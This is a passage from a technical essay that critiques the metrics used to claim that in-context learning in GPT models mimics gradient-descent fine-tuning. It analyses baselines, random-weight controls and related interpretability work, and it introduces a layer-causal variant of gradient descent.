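| SimAM | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.435 |
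| SimAM-delta | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.267 |

Their normalised average is almost identical to the original 0.186, so the replication worked. Without the scaling, the score fell on every dataset, and the average dropped by 45 per cent to 0.102. The largest fall was on AGNews, for which Dai and colleagues had used a learning rate of 0.2, compared with 0.00016 on SST5. That fits the formula, because higher learning rates usually produce longer updates. But the learning rate can't be the only factor, because it was 0.003 for both MR and Subj, but the score fell by 0.05 on MR and 0.12 on Subj.

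Leaving out the scaling creates a different weakness. Suppose in-context learning halves the zero-shot output $z$ and fine-tuning shortens it by a tenth. The changes are $-0.5z$ and $-0.1z$, which have a cosine similarity of 1, although neither procedure has changed the direction of the output. This could happen in a real model, because the demonstrations take attention away from the query text, which shrinks its contribution. A safer measure would remove the part of each change that lies along $z$ and compare what is left. Unrelated updates would then score about zero whatever their length, and shortening alone would not count as agreement. Neither group reported such a score.

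### Attention weights before softmax

SimAM has a more obvious problem because it compares the raw attention weights instead of the changes to them. In-context learning and fine-tuning start from the same model and query text, so both sets of weights contain much of the zero-shot pattern. If two unrelated changes are each half as long as the zero-shot vector, the resulting vectors still have a cosine similarity of $1/(1 + 0.5^2) = 0.8$.

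Dai and colleagues partly allowed for this by also reporting the similarity before fine-tuning. For the smaller model, it was 0.338, about three quarters of the final score of 0.442. The increase is better evidence than the final score, because a random change to the weights would normally have lowered the similarity.

The size of the fine-tuning update affects the increase too. Suppose that the zero-shot weights are $(1, 0, 0)$ and in-context learning changes them to $(1, 0.1, 0)$. If fine-tuning moves them in exactly the same direction but ten times as far, to $(1, 1, 0)$, the similarity is 0.77. If it makes a small unrelated change instead, to $(1, 0, 0.1)$, the similarity is 0.99. Deutch and colleagues objected to this dependence because researchers can alter the size of an update by choosing a different learning rate. Their SimAM-delta subtracts the zero-shot weights first:

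$$\text{SimAM-delta} = \cos\big(m^{(l,h)}_{\text{ICL}} - m^{(l,h)}_{\text{ZSL}},\; m^{(l,h)}_{\text{FT}} - m^{(l,h)}_{\text{ZSL}}\big).$$

In the example, it is 1 for the large change in the right direction and 0 for the unrelated one.

The average was 0.435 for SimAM and 0.267 for SimAM-delta. Differences between the datasets suggest that the zero-shot weights cause this gap. On SST2, where Dai and colleagues had found the highest similarity before fine-tuning (0.555), the score falls from 0.59 with SimAM to 0.15 with SimAM-delta. On AGNews and CB, where the similarity before fine-tuning was only 0.152, SimAM-delta is slightly higher than SimAM. The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of two fine-tuning methods.

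SimAM-delta doesn't solve a further problem, which comes from using weights before softmax. Consider a head that attends to two words, with raw weights of $(1, 0)$ in one setting and $(0, 1)$ in the other. Their cosine similarity is 0. Adding 10 to every entry gives $(11, 10)$ and $(10, 11)$, and now

$$\cos = \frac{11 \cdot 10 + 10 \cdot 11}{11^2 + 10^2} = \frac{220}{221} \approx 0.995.$$

The softmax gives both versions the same attention weights because the factor $e^{10}$ appears in the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The head puts 73 per cent of its attention on the first word in one setting and on the second word in the other. The raw weights look nearly identical even though the model attends to different words.

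Such constants arise easily. A raw weight is the dot product of a key with the query vector $q$, so if all keys contain the same vector $b$, every raw weight contains the number $b \cdot q$. SimAM-delta removes this number if it stays the same, but learning can change it. If the zero-shot weights are $(0, 0)$, changes to $(11, 10)$ and $(10, 11)$ have a SimAM-delta of 0.995, as before. SimAM-delta can also understate similarity. Changes to $(11, 10)$ and $(-9, -10)$ have a SimAM-delta of about −0.995, although both settings divide attention between the two words in the same proportions.

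One remedy would be to subtract the average change over the query text before computing the cosine. In a prompt with demonstrations, adding a constant only to the query text's attention scores draws attention away from the demonstrations, but it doesn't change how the model divides attention within the query text, which is all that SimAM covers.

The demonstrations also move the query text to a later position in the prompt. Many language models attend heavily to the first token of a prompt, whatever it is, an effect called an attention sink. That token belongs to the query text in the zero-shot and fine-tuned settings, but to a demonstration in the in-context setting, and SimAM leaves out the demonstration tokens. Some of the in-context change may therefore come from the query text's new position and not from anything the model has learnt. This would probably lower SimAM-delta, since fine-tuning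 leaves the query text at the start.

### Random vectors as a baseline

Dai and colleagues used a random vector as the baseline for SimAOU. In $d$ dimensions, its cosine similarity with any fixed vector varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. With 2,048 dimensions that is 0.022, so a similarity of 0.186 would be more than eight standard deviations above zero. Averaging over hundreds of queries reduces the random variation further. Almost any regularity shared by the two changes would beat this baseline, and they already share a lot, including the model, the query and the prompt template.

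The scaling also did not affect the random baseline, because the random vector replaced the whole difference between two outputs. If Dai and colleagues had instead replaced only the fine-tuned output with a random vector of length one and then subtracted the zero-shot output, both changes would have contained part of $-z$. For an in-context update as long as $z$, the baseline would have been about 0.27, higher than the score it was meant to be compared with. Deutch and colleagues describe the baseline as a random output minus the zero-shot output, but a score near zero would then require the random output to be much longer than the other outputs.

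Vectors inside real models are far from random. In *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025), Luisto compared input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, in several language models. In the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 768 dimensions, two different tokens had an average similarity of 0.27, and about three quarters of all pairs scored above 0.23. The average was 0.31 for GPT-2 medium but only 0.02 for RoBERTa-base, so no single chance level applies to all models. Hidden states also vary between models. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that the last hidden states of different prompts had an average similarity of about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models and about 0.8 in Pythia.

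A few large entries can inflate cosine similarity. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) explains that two otherwise different vectors approach a cosine similarity of 1 if they have a very large entry in the same place. For example, if two random vectors have 768 entries of typical size 1, setting the first entry of each to 100 raises their similarity from about zero to about 0.93. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case. When the researchers averaged the vectors of all tokens in a text, they had to exclude a single early token because it dominated the average and gave even random pairs of words a similarity of almost exactly 1.

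These figures are for whole vectors. SimAOU compares changes in vectors, and the subtraction removes anything that stays constant, so the figures aren't the right baseline for it. A suitable baseline would use real but unrelated changes, such as those from in-context learning on film reviews and fine-tuning on labelled news articles.

An average cosine similarity of 0.186 is small even without a better baseline. If the fine-tuning change is projected onto the in-context change, the projection has only 3.5 per cent of the fine-tuning change's squared length ($0.186^2 \approx 0.035$), and the rest is perpendicular. A more generous reading assumes that both changes consist of the same common part plus unrelated parts of equal length, in which case the common part makes up 18.6 per cent of the squared length of each. Both calculations treat the average as a single cosine, but Deutch and colleagues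 found that similarity differed considerably between layers.

### Corrected answers without a base rate

Rec2FTP doesn't involve vectors. It is the share of fine-tuning's corrections that in-context learning makes too. Dai and colleagues gave no baseline for it, and zero would be the wrong one. On a task with two labels, even a model that guesses at random would match about half of the corrections. An accurate model would match most of them, so the scores are best read next to the in-context accuracies:

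| Dataset | 1.3B Rec2FTP | 1.3B in-context accuracy | 2.7B Rec2FTP | 2.7B in-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 91.84 | 92.7 | 96.83 | 95.0 |
| SST5 | 66.67 | 45.0 | 71.60 | 46.5 |
| MR | 97.08 | 89.0 | 95.83 | 91.3 |
| Subj | 87.17 | 90.0 | 87.63 | 90.3 |
| AGNews | 83.08 | 79.2 | 84.44 | 80.3 |
| CB | 87.50 | 57.1 | 100.00 | 55.4 |

Rec2FTP and accuracy differ by at most about four percentage points on SST2, Subj and AGNews, and Rec2FTP is lower than accuracy for both models on Subj. But Rec2FTP is far higher than accuracy on SST5 and CB, so accuracy alone can't explain the Rec2FTP scores on all six datasets.

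Rec2FTP should be compared with how often in-context learning corrects a zero-shot error that fine-tuning did not correct. Overall accuracy is not quite the right baseline, because it includes queries that the model already answered correctly zero-shot. If the baseline rate were 40 per cent and Rec2FTP were 90 per cent, the two procedures would tend to correct the same errors. Dai and colleagues did not publish this rate, and it can't be calculated from the accuracies they reported.

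The CB results show how little one can conclude from a high Rec2FTP score. CB has only 56 validation examples, of which the smaller model answered 21 correctly zero-shot, 31 after fine-tuning and 32 with demonstrations. Fine-tuning must therefore have corrected at least ten errors. The Rec2FTP score of 87.50 per cent is seven eighths, so the number of corrections must be a multiple of eight, and only 16 and 24 are possible. If it was 16, in-context learning made 14 of the same corrections, and it could also have corrected anywhere from none to 18 of the 19 errors that fine-tuning left. If it corrected none of them, the two sets of corrections overlap almost perfectly, but if it corrected 18, there is no sign of a link between them. Fine-tuning must also have spoilt at least six answers that had been correct, which Rec2FTP leaves out.

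Even a score well above the base rate might only show that some errors are easy to correct, and that any helpful change to the model might correct them. For example, if a model called too many reviews "Negative" zero-shot, most of its errors would be positive reviews, and either a prompt or a weight update could correct many of them by making "Positive" more probable. To rule this out, one would have to compare in-context learning with another way of improving the model that involves no gradient descent on the demonstrations, such as a better-worded instruction.

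### Attention to the demonstrations

The Kendall correlation compares two rankings of the demonstration tokens. The first ranks them by in-context attention, and the second is a substitute ranking for fine-tuning, which Dai and colleagues computed from the query vectors they recorded during training.

Using query vectors as the substitute doesn't follow from the dual form of the fine-tuning. In that form, the keys are the inputs to the trained layer. The fine-tuning trained the key and value matrices, whose inputs are the token vectors $x'_i$. Query vectors would be the right choice if gradient descent had trained the combined matrix $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ directly.

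One can also compute both rankings without any fine-tuning, because the original model has a query vector for every demonstration token. If the updates are small, the recorded query vectors will stay close to the originals. The published scores suggest that fine-tuning has little effect on the correlation. For the smaller model, the learning rate was 0.0005 on SST2 and 400 times higher on AGNews, yet the correlations were 0.192 and 0.190. On SST5, where fine-tuning produced only two more correct answers, the correlation was still 0.151. Dai and colleagues could have checked this directly by repeating the measurement with a learning rate of zero.

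The two rankings would probably be correlated anyway. Both are based on dot products with a query vector for the same final token, and the model computes the key and the query vector of a demonstration token from the same input. Every demonstration also repeats template words such as "Review" and "Sentiment". If these words rank high in both lists, each additional demonstration adds more pairs of tokens in the same order. The random attention weights that Dai and colleagues used for comparison have none of this structure. Deutch and colleagues left the measure out of their replication, so the scores of 0.193 and 0.214 still have no meaningful control.

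### The same problems in other research

Researchers who compare the hidden states of different neural networks have run into similar difficulties. Two networks don't share a coordinate system, so a direct cosine similarity between their vectors would be meaningless. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoid this by building a table for each network of how similar its vectors are for every pair of inputs, then measuring how well the two tables agree.

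*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that similarity scores can't be interpreted without a baseline. The average CKA of two unrelated sets of vectors is above zero and rises with the ratio of dimensions $d$ to samples $n$. For independent random data, it is roughly $d/(n+d)$, or 0.5 when $d = n$. Reporting only the best match among many pairs of layers raises the score further, because more comparisons make a high score by chance more likely.

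Their solution is to shuffle the inputs of one network, so that each vector has the wrong partner, and to recompute the score many times. The 95th percentile of the resulting scores becomes the new zero point $\tau$:

$$s_{\text{calibrated}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right).$$

If the observed score is 0.5 and $\tau$ is 0.4, for example, the calibrated score is only 0.17. Gröger and colleagues applied the method to earlier evidence that image models and language models become more alike as they grow more capable. Calibration lowered the correlation between linear CKA similarity and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45. A measure based on whether the same inputs are nearest neighbours in both models still had a correlation of about 0.85 after calibration.

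A similar test for SimAOU could pair the in-context change for one film review with the fine-tuning change for a different review. If the score hardly fell, the similarity would have to come from something all reviews share, such as the answer format. The size of the drop would show how much of the similarity is specific to each query. A small drop would not rule out gradient descent, which might also push every query in a common direction.

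Changing the measure of similarity can reverse a conclusion. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, re-examined the claim that language models for code represent other programming languages in a Python-like way. The evidence came from averaging the token vectors in each program and comparing the averages by cosine similarity. If all token vectors share a common part, averaging over more tokens keeps that part but cancels more of the differences, so longer texts look more alike whatever they contain. In one of their simulations, each token vector combined a common vector of length 10 with a random vector of 4,096 entries, which had a standard deviation of 1. By their formula, two averages over 10 such vectors have an expected similarity of about 0.20, and two averages over 100 have about 0.71. In CodeLlama-7B, relative text length explained 72 per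 cent of the variation in similarity to Python. When similarity was measured with CKA instead, its relationship with length was much weaker and had the opposite sign.

Mitra and Kumar recommend CKA as the default, which is hard to reconcile with the findings of Gröger and colleagues. Mitra and Kumar report an average CKA of 0.9997 in Mistral-7B for matching tokens in English and French sentences, and take this as real convergence between the languages. But the model's vectors have 4,096 dimensions and a sentence has few matching tokens. With twenty tokens, independent random vectors would score above 0.99. Real hidden states vary in fewer directions than random vectors do, so their chance level should be lower, but measuring it would require a shuffled comparison. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) also warns about spurious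 CKA scores when there are many features and few samples.

High scores can be misleading even with plenty of data. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started with random noise and adjusted it until its similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains was close to the maximum. For some recordings, the adjusted data had a CKA score near 1 but still lacked information about the monkeys' task that the recordings contained. CKA depends mostly on the directions in which the data vary most, and the task information can lie in other directions. The score at which the adjusted data contained a reasonable amount of task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure and the dataset, so Cloos and colleagues found no general threshold for a good score.

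*The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that RSA and CKA depend only on the hidden states, so two models can have a perfect RSA score even though their gradients differ. SimAOU is a different measure, but it also compares only activations. A high score therefore could not establish that a gradient produced them.

Low scores are also ambiguous. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can push RSA towards zero even when one network contains the other's representation. Noise can lower a cosine too. If in-context learning and fine-tuning made an identical change to the attention output, but each also added an unrelated change three times as long, SimAOU would be $1/(1+9) = 0.1$, about the average that Deutch and colleagues measured. The corrected score is therefore weak evidence for a correspondence but doesn't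 rule one out.

Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, add that the choice of what to compare can matter more than the choice of measure. They used RSA to test how well speech models represent the acoustic arrangement of vowels, which is measurable from the sound itself. Pretrained models scored about 0.05 higher than simple features of the sound spectrum. Changing which vowels they included, but not how many, moved this gap by 0.146 on average. The comparisons of in-context learning and fine-tuning involve many such choices, including the token, the layers and the datasets. Four of the six datasets, for instance, consist of short texts to classify by sentiment or subjectivity.

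Khaous and Wisniewski also tested models that should do badly, to give their scores a scale. The pretrained models typically scored 0.90, but the baselines were well above zero. A model trained only on images scored 0.33, and networks with the same architectures as the speech models but random weights scored 0.50.

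## What untrained models score

A transformer with random weights can't learn from demonstrations in its prompt, but one can still compare how prompting it with demonstrations and fine-tuning it on them change its attention. Deutch and colleagues did this with an untrained copy of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT model. Its SimAOU was about the same as the trained model's, but its SimAM-delta was lower on average.

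### Why random weights are a useful baseline

The control relies on the premise that models acquire in-context learning during pretraining. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) followed a broader form of this ability over the course of training, by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th and the 50th token of a text:

$$\text{score} = \text{Loss}(500) - \text{Loss}(50).$$

A negative score means the model predicts better when it has more earlier text. An untrained model gives every token nearly the same probability, regardless of its position in the text, so its score is close to zero. The paper reports that the score changed abruptly during a short interval of training, which it calls a phase change.

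If in-context learning and fine-tuning look similar in an untrained model, a learned optimiser can't be the reason. Deutch and colleagues therefore argue that such similarity is not a sign of learned mesa-optimisation. The same score in a trained model is weak evidence for an optimiser, because the score would probably have been positive without one. Only a higher score than the untrained model's could support the hypothesis, and even that would need careful interpretation, since training gives a model many abilities besides in-context learning.

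High scores in models with random weights are consistent with the view that implicit gradient descent belongs to the architecture, since the dual form holds for any weights, and that pretraining only makes it useful. On that view, however, implicit gradient descent would explain little of in-context learning, because models that can't learn from demonstrations would perform it too. The explanation would have to come from what pretraining adds, which the similarity scores don't identify.

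### The scores

Deutch and colleagues compared the trained model with a completely untrained model and with one that kept the trained model's input and output embeddings, positional embeddings and layer normalisation parameters but had random weights elsewhere. The averages in the last row are simple means of the five rounded scores and do not appear in their paper.

| Dataset | SimAOU, trained | SimAOU, random with trained embeddings | SimAOU, random | SimAM-delta, trained | SimAM-delta, random with trained embeddings | SimAM-delta, random |
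|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.05 ± 0.01 | 0.11 ± 0.02 | 0.09 ± 0.00 | 0.15 ± 0.02 | 0.09 ± 0.02 | 0.11 ± 0.04 |
| SST5 | 0.04 ± 0.02 | 0.06 ± 0.00 | 0.07 ± 0.03 | 0.31 ± 0.02 | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.05 ± 0.03 |
| MR | 0.17 ± 0.03 | 0.24 ± 0.00 | 0.18 ± 0.03 | 0.14 ± 0.05 | 0.18 ± 0.02 | 0.16 ± 0.03 |
| Subj | 0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.20 ± 0.00 | 0.06 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.07 | 0.16 ± 0.02 | 0.17 ± 0.03 |
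| CB | 0.11 ± 0.01 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.01 | 0.05 ± 0.10 | 0.26 ± 0.05 |
| Average | 0.086 | 0.124 | 0.088 | 0.220 | 0.102 | 0.150 |

The trained model has the highest SimAOU score only on CB, the smallest dataset, and its average is no better than the random model's. The random model with trained embeddings does better than both. So a model can score well on SimAOU on these tasks without being able to learn in context.

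The SimAM-delta results are mixed. The trained model scores highest on SST2, SST5 and Subj. It comes last on MR, though the three scores there are close, and it practically ties with the random model on CB. Most of its average lead over the random model comes from SST5. Without that dataset, the averages would be 0.20 for the trained model and 0.18 for the random one. SST5 is also the dataset where Dai and colleagues' fine-tuning was least useful, correcting almost nothing.

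Deutch and colleagues correctly write in their discussion of the table that the untrained baselines "slightly exceed" the trained model in SimAOU. However, they say in the introduction that untrained models reach scores "at least as good" as those of trained models, and in the conclusion that untrained models score higher. Neither statement is limited to SimAOU, and the SimAM-delta scores contradict both.

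Deutch and colleagues also call the result strong evidence against the strong correspondence. More accurately, the control removes a reason to believe in the correspondence, and the low scores are the evidence against it. If in-context learning closely mimicked fine-tuning, the two should change the attention output in nearly the same direction, but a cosine of 0.086 corresponds to an angle of 85 degrees. They acknowledge in a footnote that their measures assume a particular correspondence in every layer, so a looser one remains possible.

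The table leaves out AGNews, the dataset on which the trained model scored highest on both measures, with 0.18 for SimAOU and 0.50 for SimAM-delta. Over all six datasets, the trained model averages 0.102 and 0.267. To match those averages, the random model would have to score 0.17 on AGNews for SimAOU, which is plausible, and 0.85 for SimAM-delta, which is far above anything in the table. Leaving out AGNews therefore probably makes the two models' SimAM-delta scores look closer than they are.

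The table also omits the normalised SimAOU that Dai and colleagues used, so their 0.186 still can't be compared directly with a random model's score. The scaling would inflate a random model's score too, however.

### Where a positive score can come from

A random network could score above zero because both procedures receive the same demonstrations, query and template, because of how the embeddings are arranged, or because residual connections carry token vectors through all the layers. The dual form may also contribute, but it can't explain a positive score on its own, since two changes can have the same algebraic form and point in unrelated directions.

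A rough calculation suggests how these factors might work together. In a newly initialised transformer, the weights are usually small, so the raw attention scores are close to zero and the softmax spreads attention almost evenly. A head then outputs approximately $W_V\bar{x}$, where $\bar{x}$ is the average vector of the tokens it attends to. If demonstrations make up a share $\lambda$ of those tokens, adding them changes the output by about

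$$\lambda\, W_V\big(\bar{x}_{\text{demonstrations}} - \bar{x}_{\text{query text}}\big).$$

Fine-tuning changes the value matrix, and by changing the layers below it also alters the token vectors that reach this layer. To a first approximation, the change in the output is

$$\Delta W_V\,\bar{x}_{\text{query text}} + W_V\,\Delta\bar{x}_{\text{query text}}.$$

In the first layer, the second term is zero because no layer below has changed. The first term is a sum of error signals, which backpropagation computes from the weights above $W_V$. Since $W_V$ is random, it maps the demonstration tokens to a direction unrelated to those signals, so the similarity in the first layer should be about zero.

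In higher layers, the second term matters. Because Dai and colleagues fine-tuned on the wording of the demonstrations as well as the labels, gradient descent pushes the residual stream towards the output vectors of the demonstrations' words. It also does this for the query text if the query's token vectors resemble those of the demonstrations, which shared template words such as "Review" make more likely. Many GPT models use the same vector for a word at the input and the output. In such a model, $\Delta\bar{x}_{\text{query text}}$ would point partly towards the demonstration tokens, which in-context learning mixes directly into the attention average. The same matrix $W_V$ then transforms both, and random matrices roughly preserve angles, so the two outputs would have a positive cosine.

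Deutch and colleagues did not test this mechanism. If it is correct, the similarity in a random model should start near zero in the first layer and largely disappear when the output embeddings are drawn independently of the input embeddings. Their layer-by-layer scores do not cover the random models.

They tested only one of the possible causes, the embeddings, and only together with the layer normalisation parameters. Trained embeddings raised the random model's SimAOU from 0.06 to 0.20 on Subj and from 0.18 to 0.24 on MR, but lowered it from 0.04 to 0.01 on CB. Trained embeddings also lowered SimAM-delta on four of the five datasets. The arrangement of the embeddings therefore affects the scores, but not in a consistent direction. One could test the role of the shared demonstrations by prompting a random model with one set and fine-tuning it on another. Removing the residual connections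 would test their role, but would also produce a rather different network.

### Learning rates for a model that only guesses

Dai and colleagues selected learning rates by validation accuracy, which makes little sense for a random model because its answers are guesses at almost any learning rate. Deutch and colleagues write that they reused the original hyperparameters when they compared two kinds of fine-tuning. They describe no separate tuning for the random models and do not say whether they also drew new random weights for each of the three seeds.

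The learning rate may not matter much here. When steps are small, doubling the rate roughly doubles the change in the attention output without altering its direction, and cosine similarity depends only on direction. The rates for SST2, SST5, MR and Subj were all 0.003 or lower. But whether a step is small also depends on the size of the gradients, which can be very different in a random network. Deutch and colleagues have made their code public, so others could repeat the comparison with rates ten times higher and lower. If the scores hardly changed, the missing details would not affect the comparison much.

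### Few seeds and one old model

Three seeds are few, but the scores vary little between them. If we treat the ± values as independent errors, the random model's average SimAOU is 0.002 ± 0.012 higher than the trained model's. This doesn't show that random models score higher, but it rules out a large advantage for the trained model on these five datasets. On SimAM-delta, the trained model leads by 0.070 ± 0.025, which is unlikely to be due to the choice of seeds. Neither calculation accounts for the choice of datasets, which matters more because one dataset produces about three quarters of the lead on SimAM-delta.

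The control also covers only one architecture, which is small by today's standards. Dai and colleagues used the same 1.3-billion-parameter model, so the control still applies to their evidence from that model. But the result can't simply be extended to their 2.7-billion-parameter model, let alone to current ones. Someone who finds a high similarity in a larger model would have to measure a random version of that model too.

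### Equal scores, different causes

The objection that two models can have the same score for different reasons is harder to answer. The near-uniform attention of a random network might produce similarity that fades as training makes attention more selective, and learned gradient descent could then replace it. Suppose that the similarity from near-uniform attention falls from 0.09 to 0.03 during training, while a learned optimiser adds 0.06. The score would stay at 0.09, so subtracting the random model's score would wrongly imply that the optimiser contributed nothing.

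Trained models may be more prone than random ones to changes that add the same number to all raw attention weights, which can inflate SimAM-delta. If so, the trained model's higher SimAM-delta could come from an effect of training that has nothing to do with implicit gradient descent.

The random baseline therefore can't be used to measure how much of a trained model's score is trivial. But it does show that a score of this size doesn't require an optimiser, so a defender of the claim needs evidence that separates the two explanations. Saved versions of a model from different stages of training could provide it. If similarity stayed flat and then rose during the phase change in which in-context learning appears, a link between the two would be more credible. If similarity was highest at the start and then drifted independently of in-context performance, the trivial explanation would gain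 support.

### The same control in interpretability research

Comparisons with random networks have a longer history in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed them for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most for a classifier's decision. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, either all at once, progressively through the layers or one layer at a time, and checked whether the maps changed. If a map is supposed to explain what a model has learnt, it should depend on the weights, which store what was learnt.

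Some popular methods, including guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed. They produced maps that did not depend on the model's parameters or training data, despite doing well on other measures, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). Adebayo and colleagues also compared models trained on correct labels with models trained on shuffled labels. Shuffling removes the relation between images and labels but keeps the general effects of training. A comparable control for SimAOU would be a language model trained on text with its words in random order, since it would have trained weights but would be unlikely to learn from demonstrations.

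The outcome of such tests can depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation now passed, because its maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random model. Different language tasks could likewise separate trained from random models on SimAOU. Tasks with invented labels would be a good choice, because a trained model would have to use the demonstrations to learn what the labels mean.

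More recent work applies the control to sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few directions, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each latent stands for a recognisable concept. To score this automatically, they have a language model describe the texts that activate a latent, then measure how well it can use the description to tell correctly marked examples from incorrectly marked ones.

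Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on trained and random Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, latents from the random models got interpretability scores similar to those from the trained models. As a control, the researchers replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token occurred, so that no token had a stable representation. Scores then fell to near chance, which suggests that the random models had scored well because they preserved information about the input token.

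Heap and colleagues tested several kinds of random model. One had the weights from before the first training step. In others, they replaced each trained matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. These re-randomised models resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained one did, possibly because their weights had the same overall size as the trained weights. It would be useful to add a re-randomised GPT to Deutch and colleagues' SimAOU comparison, because its attention would be less uniform than that of a newly initialised model.

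The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest Pythia model than for the largest. This result comes from a different measure, so it doesn't show how SimAOU scores would change with model size, but it is a reason not to assume that larger models would show a wider gap.

Heap and colleagues did distinguish the trained models from the random ones with a different measure, how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if latents there represented more abstract concepts. In random models, latents at every depth mostly responded to one or a few tokens. The models were therefore very different inside despite their similar interpretability scores. Likewise, equal SimAOU scores don't imply that a trained and a random GPT process demonstrations the same way.

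Random networks don't always score as high as trained ones, so a good measure can pass this control. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones, and another study in which interpretability scores clearly distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers. The speech models that Khaous and Wisniewski tested also scored far above their random counterparts.

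Another control keeps the trained model and randomises parts of the method. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or let them move only a limited distance from their starting values. On activations from trained language models, these restricted autoencoders did almost as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits to the model's knowledge. The version with limited movement could still learn a good deal, because its directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, which allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with a direction at right angles to the start.

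The equivalent test for in-context learning would keep the trained GPT and replace the fine-tuning updates with random changes to the key and value matrices, matched in size to the real updates. SimAOU would be computed as before. Because the model stays the same, differences between trained and random networks could not affect the result. If random changes scored as high as gradient updates, the similarity would not depend on gradients. If they scored near zero, gradient updates would share something specific with in-context learning, although it might only be that both make words from the demonstrations more likely. Fine-tuning on the same demonstrations with shuffled labels would help to test this possibility, because it keeps the words but removes the information about the task.

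## Gradient descent that respects the order of the layers

Deutch and colleagues questioned the similarity scores and also raised an objection that does not depend on any measurement. Fine-tuning changes a model's lower layers using information from its higher layers, but a forward pass carries information only upwards. They designed a version of fine-tuning without this mismatch and tested whether it resembles in-context learning more closely.

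### Layer causality

Take a network with three layers, each of which multiplies its input by a single weight. All three weights are 1, the input $x$ is 1 and the target $y$ is 2, so the output of 1 is too low. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for the first layer is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = (w_3w_2w_1x - y)\,w_3w_2x = -1,$$

and gradient descent raises $w_1$. Now change only the third weight, to $-1$. The output becomes $-1$, the gradient for the first layer becomes $(-3)\cdot(-1) = 3$, and gradient descent lowers $w_1$. A change in layer 3 has reversed the update to layer 1.

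In a forward pass, layer 1 outputs $w_1x$ regardless of the third weight. Similarly, demonstrations can change the output of a transformer's first layer, but that change doesn't depend on layer 3's weights. Deutch and colleagues call this restriction layer causality. A change that agreed with fine-tuning in one of the two small networks would therefore point the wrong way in the other.

The restriction remains even if the model finishes one demonstration before starting the next. By the second demonstration, the model has run the first through all its layers, but layer 1 can still attend only to the vectors that enter layer 1. But in fine-tuning with one update per demonstration, the final loss on the first demonstration changes layer 1 before the model processes the second.

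The objection applies to the strong correspondence, especially the layer-by-layer form that SimAOU measures, but it is not a proof. Pretraining adjusts all layers together, so layer 1 could in principle learn to approximate the gradient that layer 3 would send back. But that gradient depends on the model's error on the particular demonstration, so layer 1 would have to approximate in advance most of what the layers above it compute. The objection also doesn't rule out that in-context learning and fine-tuning could produce the same final answers in different ways.

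The shallow correspondence avoids the problem because each layer performs one step of gradient descent on the small implicit model. *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* proves this for stacked layers with the weights that von Oswald and colleagues constructed. Each layer needs only the inputs and the errors left after the previous steps, and it gets both from the layers below. A transformer can also run the backward pass of a smaller transformer in the right order if it uses layers above those that ran the smaller model's forward pass.

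### The LCGD algorithm

Deutch and colleagues gave every layer its own loss so that fine-tuning would respect layer causality. They relied on earlier work on "early exit", which found that a language model can often predict the next token well without its upper layers. The usual explanation is that each layer refines a prediction already present in the residual stream. If so, the components that normally turn the last layer's output into probabilities can also turn any earlier layer's output into a provisional prediction.

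Layer-causal gradient descent (LCGD) processes the demonstrations one token at a time. For token $i$, it works as follows:

1. Each attention layer $\ell$ computes its output $\hat h_i^{\ell}$. The algorithm treats the vectors entering the layer as constants, an operation called "stop gradient", so no gradient can flow to the layers below.
2. The model's final layer normalisation and output embedding matrix, together written $U$, convert $\hat h_i^{\ell}$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary. $U$ stays frozen.
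3. The cross-entropy loss compares these scores with the actual next token. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the layer's provisional prediction gives to that token.
4. Gradient descent changes the layer's key and value matrices to reduce this loss, and the new matrices take effect at the next token.

Adding up the losses of all $L$ layers gives

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\text{CE}\big(U(\hat h_i^{\ell}),\, e_{i+1}\big),$$

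where $e_{i+1}$ represents the next token. The sum lets the software update all layers at once, but the stop-gradient operation ensures that each layer responds only to its own term. The idea resembles greedy layer-wise training, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2006 as a way to find good starting weights for deep networks.

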